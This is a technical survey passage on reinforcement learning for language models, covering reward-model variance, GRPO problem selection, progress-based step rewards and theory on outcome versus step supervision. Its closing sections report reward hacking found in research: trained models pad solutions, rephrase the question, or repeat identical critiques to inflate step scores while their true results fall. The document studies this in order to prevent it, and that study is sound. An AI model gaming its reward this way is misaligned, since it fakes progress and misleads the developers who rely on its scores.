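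More feedback per episode can still save a lot of computing. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a stronger model grades every token the learner writes. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a learner reached 70% on a mathematics competition in 1,800 hours of processor time instead of 17,920. Learning was about ten times faster, which is less than proportional to the added feedback, since an answer contains far more than ten tokens. The method also needs a teacher that is already good at the task. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend a single reward per answer for models that can still discover better behaviour, and token-by-token teaching for compressing behaviour a model has already found.

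### Information that a learner can't use

Suppose the designer of the 20-move task hides the correct sequence in the last decimal places of the first reward. That number then carries all 20 bits, but a Q-learner or a policy-gradient learner treats it as a slightly larger or smaller reward and is no closer to finding the second move. Ord similarly argues that a 32-bit graded reward for a language model could in theory carry 32 bits, but that it isn't clear the model could extract more than a few of them.

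*Verification with Transfer* (2026) distinguishes the information a learner receives from the information it can use. It measures the difference by how many extra times the learner must ask a checker whether an answer is right.

Limits on computation can also make a reward more useful than its number of bits would imply. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about which moves are best from the result of a game. A real learner can't work out the best moves from the rules alone, so it can improve a great deal from results even though they add no information in the strict sense.

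## Reward variance and step-by-step rewards in training language models

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning can use the pass-or-fail checkers of the previous section for mathematics and code. For qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can check, they train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its score as the reward.

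The difference between one-step and long-run gaps depends on what counts as an action. If the whole answer is one action, each episode has a single step, so the two gaps are equal. If each token is an action, the reward arrives only after the last token, so the one-step gap is zero at every earlier token, as in the 20-move task with sparse or delayed rewards.

Both descriptions fit the same training run, but they raise different questions: how much scores should differ between answers, if the whole answer is one action, and whether to reward intermediate steps, if each token or line of reasoning is an action.

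### Why similar scores slow training

Benchmarks mostly rank reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that an accurate reward model can still teach very slowly if its reward variance is low. For a given prompt, the reward variance is

Var = the average of (r(y) − r̄)² over the answers y that the language model writes,

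where r(y) is the score of answer y and r̄ is the average score. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent answers. Answers that the model almost never writes hardly affect it.

The soft-max learner from the section on ExpAdaRD shows why this matters. If each whole answer is an action, policy gradient changes the parameter for answer y in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − r̄). This product is close to zero for likely answers with similar scores, because r(y) − r̄ is small, and for unlikely answers, because π(y) is small. The parameters therefore hardly change, and the average reward rises no faster than the reward variance allows.

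This describes only the start of training, and the gradient might grow quickly afterwards. Razin and colleagues rule that out by proving that the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low. For a network that chooses tokens by soft-max, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start)^(−1/3).

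Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward that the designer cares about. It also depends on the length of the answers and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In a small example, a prompt has three possible answers, of which X is truly the best and Z the worst.

| Answer | Chance at the start | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
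|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Y | just under 50% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Z | one in a million | 0 | 0.5 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B ranks Y and Z in the wrong order. But the reward variance is 0.000026 under A and 0.25 under B. With exact gradients and one parameter per answer, raising the chance of X from 50% to 90% takes 100 times as long under A as under B. Ignoring constants, the theorem guarantees a slowdown of at least about 21 times. A's scores can't fairly be stretched to a wider range, because both models already use the full range from 0 to 1.

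If the language model instead starts with Z at just under 50% and Y at one in a million, the result reverses. The likely answers now differ by 1 under A and by 0.5 under B, so the model learns twice as fast under A. Razin and colleagues prove in general that two starting models can need different reward models, even when both starting models have the same average true reward. Like ExpAdaRD's criterion, reward variance depends on the current policy.

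They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but still raises the true reward quickly, because it scores one good answer far above the others. Their bound on the time needed is inversely proportional to the initial probability of that answer, so it is small only if the language model already writes the answer fairly often. The results that compare reward models assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer.

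High variance can also be misleading. In Laud and DeJong's variance-mean ratio, variance is noise that hides the better action. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to A's scores would raise their measured variance to about 0.25 without adding any information about which answers are better. The definition of reward variance avoids this problem by assuming that an answer always gets the same score, but a judge that gives the same answer randomly varying scores would not fit it. Variance also rises if a reward model gives extra points for a confident tone, whether or not confident answers are better.

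### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from a standard dataset. They used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They then trained five weaker reward models on its rankings of answers, varying how many of those answers came from Pythia. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward, which kept the same ranking but had smaller differences between most answers' scores, and put all scores on a common scale.

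| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built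 to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy is unlikely to hold in general.

A second experiment used four public reward models with several starting models from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model varied with the starting model, as the theory predicts. One reward model had the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because this reward model was inaccurate. Higher variance makes the reward model's score rise faster, but whether the true reward rises with it depends on the reward model's accuracy.

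### Problems that are too easy or too hard

For pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is highest when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails.

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.5 and each failure's is about −0.35. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the model's update. If each of G answers passes independently with probability p, the chance that they all score the same is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

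| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance that all eight answers score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 99.2% |

The figures stay the same if the success and failure rates are swapped, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the average gradient then scales with √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 1%, the gradient is 20% as large as at 50%, compared with 4% without the division. The division would also solve the problem with reward model A in the three-answer example, because a difference of 0.01 between X and Y would count as much as a difference of 1. But it would amplify noise of that size equally, and it can't help when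 all scores are identical.

Such groups are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters try each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before training. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so about half would have produced no gradient. During training on randomly chosen problems, increasing the number of answers per problem from four to 32 only halved the share of groups with identical scores, from 62% to 31%.

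*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that the share of useful problems shrinks as a model improves, and advises developers to track it from the first step. In Koyluoglu's longer runs, however, the share stayed at about 48% for 1,000 steps with eight answers per problem. This may be because the model's accuracy on new problems rose by only about three percentage points in those runs.

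### Choosing problems by pass rate

Developers can drop problems that are too hard or too easy before training, but a fixed selection doesn't adjust as the model learns. DAPO, a method from 2025, instead discards groups of generated answers with identical scores and generates more until the batch is full. This adjusts the selection throughout training but requires the model to generate extra answers.

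Several newer methods predict which problems will be useful before the model writes anything. *LEEPS* (2026) tries problems whose usefulness is still uncertain while keeping most of each batch informative. Koyluoglu's method, TSC, sorts problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solved them. For each bin, it estimates how much the scores within a group currently vary and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. At each step, it draws a random value from each bin's range of plausible estimates and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. Estimates for bins it hasn't tried recently become more uncertain, so it eventually returns to those bins.

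The next table compares these approaches after 250 training steps, each with eight problems and eight answers per problem. The untrained model's accuracy was 37.5%.

| How training chooses problems | Accuracy on new problems | Groups with identical scores | Answers written per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Dropping problems the untrained model always or never solved | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
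| Fixed weights by difficulty | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| TSC | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Each figure averages only two runs, and this setting is one of the best for TSC. With four problems and 16 answers each, which takes the same compute, random choice reached 41.6% and TSC 41.3%. Koyluoglu tested ten ways of dividing the answers, with learning rates tuned separately, and TSC's average advantage across them was 0.64 percentage points. Its best result was 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for random choice.

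Removing uninformative groups does not reliably explain these gains. Across the ten settings, the share of these groups that TSC removed was almost uncorrelated with its gain in accuracy. In one setting, TSC removed 95.5% of them and gained 0.9 points. In two others, it removed about 55%, gaining 2.1 points in one and losing 1.4 in the other. The gain correlated strongly (0.88) with how much the problems within a step varied in difficulty. But when Koyluoglu deliberately increased this variation, accuracy improved much less than expected from the correlation, so the cause remains unclear.

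TSC also mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. It raised the share of problems solved in all 16 attempts from 14.2% to 15.1%, while the share solved at least once did not improve. Choosing which problems to train on can't create a gradient for problems with a pass rate of zero. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) addresses these problems by adding a small set of weights to the model while it writes its answers.

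Changing the reward is another option. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyses a learner that makes T decisions and earns a reward if at least n are correct. Learning is initially faster than when all T must be correct, by a factor of C(T − 1, n − 1), the number of ways to choose n − 1 items from T − 1. For 20 decisions, allowing up to two mistakes makes early learning 171 times as fast.

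Learning is much slower near the end under the relaxed rule. After a long training time t, the error shrinks like (ln t)^(−1/(T − n)), compared with √(ln t / t) under the strict rule. Ignoring constants, when t is a million the error is 27% with two permitted mistakes and 0.4% with none. The relaxed rule also violates invariance, because a policy that always makes two mistakes earns as much reward as a perfect one.

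### Rewarding progress

Developers can also score the steps of a solution. People can label each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. A cheaper method estimates the chance of success after each step by having a model finish the solution many times from there.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should be the change in this chance:

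progress = (the chance of success after the step) − (the chance before it).

A step's progress is its advantage under the policy of a second model, the prover, which completes the partial solutions. Potential-based shaping gives the same quantity if the potential is the prover's value function and the original reward is the checker's verdict. With a perfect prover, the potential is V⋆, and a step's progress is minus its long-run gap.

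The ranking of complete answers stays the same, as with any potential-based shaping. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages under any policy are valid step rewards, because maximising them also maximises the original reward.

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding the chance of success itself can fail. If the prover solves a problem 90% of the time, each step that merely restates the question earns 0.9, so ten such steps earn 9 without making any progress. Under the progress reward, they earn nothing. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance of success under strong provers, the trained model only rephrased the question.

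Progress rewards raise a different difficulty, because shaping gives nothing to a learner that compares complete returns. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by giving each step credit for the final result and for its own progress, but not for the progress of later steps:

credit for a step = (the model's own chance of success after the step) + α · (the step's progress under the prover).

A good step therefore earns extra credit even if the solution later goes wrong. However, the invariance argument no longer fully applies, and a step that suits the prover may not suit the model being trained.

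The choice of prover matters because of this. If the model serves as its own prover, the progress term repeats the advantage that policy gradient already uses, so it can only change the size of the update. A very weak prover fails after almost every step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost every step, so neither sees much difference between them. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does. For a step that raises the model's own chance from 5% to 15%, the measured progress is:

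| Attempts K | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

They prove that the guaranteed improvement from one small update grows with the variance of the progress scores over the steps the model is likely to write, and shrinks when the prover and the model disagree about which steps are good. Variance plays the same role for steps as it does for whole answers in the theorem of Razin and colleagues.

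In tests on mathematics problems with Google's Gemma models, progress rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than rewards for the final result alone, and they reached the same accuracy five to six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover, even for a 9-billion-parameter model. The speed-up is measured in training iterations, so it leaves out the many completions needed to train the network that predicts progress.

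### Whether step rewards save samples

Those experiments do not show whether step rewards contain information that can't be obtained from final results, or whether the usual algorithms use final results badly. Jia and colleagues study this question for learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in each episode add up to its known total, then pass these estimates to any algorithm that needs step rewards.

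The obvious danger is that errors cancel in the records but not under a new policy. For example, the fitted rewards might be too high before some state and too low after it. But if the records reach the state by several routes and leave it by several others, the errors have to cancel for every combination. That is possible only if every route in has nearly the same error and every route out has the opposite one, so a policy that recombines the routes is safe too. The error in a policy's estimated value is at most on the order of

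H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(N/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the records do. Apart from powers of H, final results are therefore no harder to learn from than step rewards.

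This equivalence is much weaker for language models. If the state is all the text so far, only one route leads to each state, and the errors can cancel undetected. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole answers. In the 20-move task, records of random play would have a C of about a million for the correct sequence.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learning from only the total reward for each episode. When the goal is the sum of the step rewards and coverage is good, reaching a loss of ε in a task with H steps takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. The known lower bound with a reward at each step is H³/ε². The difference is a factor of H, or 20 for a task with 20 steps.

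When an episode succeeds only if every step does, a learner may need exponentially many episodes. Ren and Xie prove that the number can be on the order of 2ᴴ, even if the environment is deterministic and the records cover each individual step well. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 episodes to bring the expected loss below 1/8. This case is closer to a long proof or calculation, in which one mistake usually ruins the result.

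Learners that explore for themselves face a similar divide. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns from final results and comes within a factor of about H of what step rewards allow, if a single set of records could cover all policies reasonably well. They also construct a two-step task in which learning from step rewards takes a number of episodes proportional to d²/ε², where d is the number of features, while learning from final results takes a number exponential in d. Even with few steps, then, learning can be difficult because the way the rewards combine can hide what each action contributed.

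Feedback on parts of an episode falls between these extremes. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divides an episode into m segments and gives a pass-or-fail verdict on each. The regret bound contains the factor

exp(H · r_max / 2m),

where r_max is the largest reward per step. With 20 steps and r_max = 1, this is about 22,000 for one verdict per episode, 148 for two and 12 for four. An exponential dependence of this kind is unavoidable. The chance of a pass is a sigmoid function of the segment's total reward, so it approaches 1 when that total is large. Good and slightly better segments then both pass almost every time, and p(1 − p) is close to zero.

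*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that the starting model limits what policy gradient can achieve with rewards based only on final results, because the model must sometimes write a complete correct answer. With step rewards, the model only needs a fair chance of writing the right next token, and even for a model that writes at random, that chance doesn't shrink as the answer gets longer. For long solutions with a pass-or-fail checker, theory gives good reasons to prefer step rewards, as long as they are correct.

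### How models exploit step rewards

Developers usually have to learn step rewards from data, and training can exploit errors in the learned scores. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a reliable checker of final answers is hard to fool but gives no direct information about the steps, while a learned scorer scores every step but can be biased. The method therefore uses the checker to control how step scores enter GRPO.

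Adding up step scores makes exploitation easier. If a learned scorer gives 0.8 to each of ten padded steps, they total 8, while three excellent steps at 0.95 total only 2.85. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports work that identified this summing as a primary cause of exploitation and greatly reduced the problem by using the minimum of the future rewards instead. In this example, the minimum is 0.95 for the excellent steps and 0.8 for the padded ones. *PRPO* (2026) argues that using the minimum discards most of the information in the other scores. PRPO instead aligns the step scores with the final result, because training on step scores alone can make the model collapse.

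Exact progress rewards avoid the padding problem because a step that makes no progress gets no reward. If the bonus is always the difference between two successive estimates from the same network, errors in the intermediate estimates cancel when the learner adds up the bonuses. Errors need not cancel when a network scores each step separately.

Researchers observed the problem as it developed in two recent experiments. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and earned step rewards for matching human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so its step reward rose while its reward for the final result fell. The researchers then had the scorer check for repetition first.

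*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with rewards for habits such as inspecting its work and reflecting on it. After 30 updates with a fixed weight on these rewards, the agent kept gathering evidence but often ran out of turns before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, hardly more than the 0.559 it reached with rewards for the final result alone.
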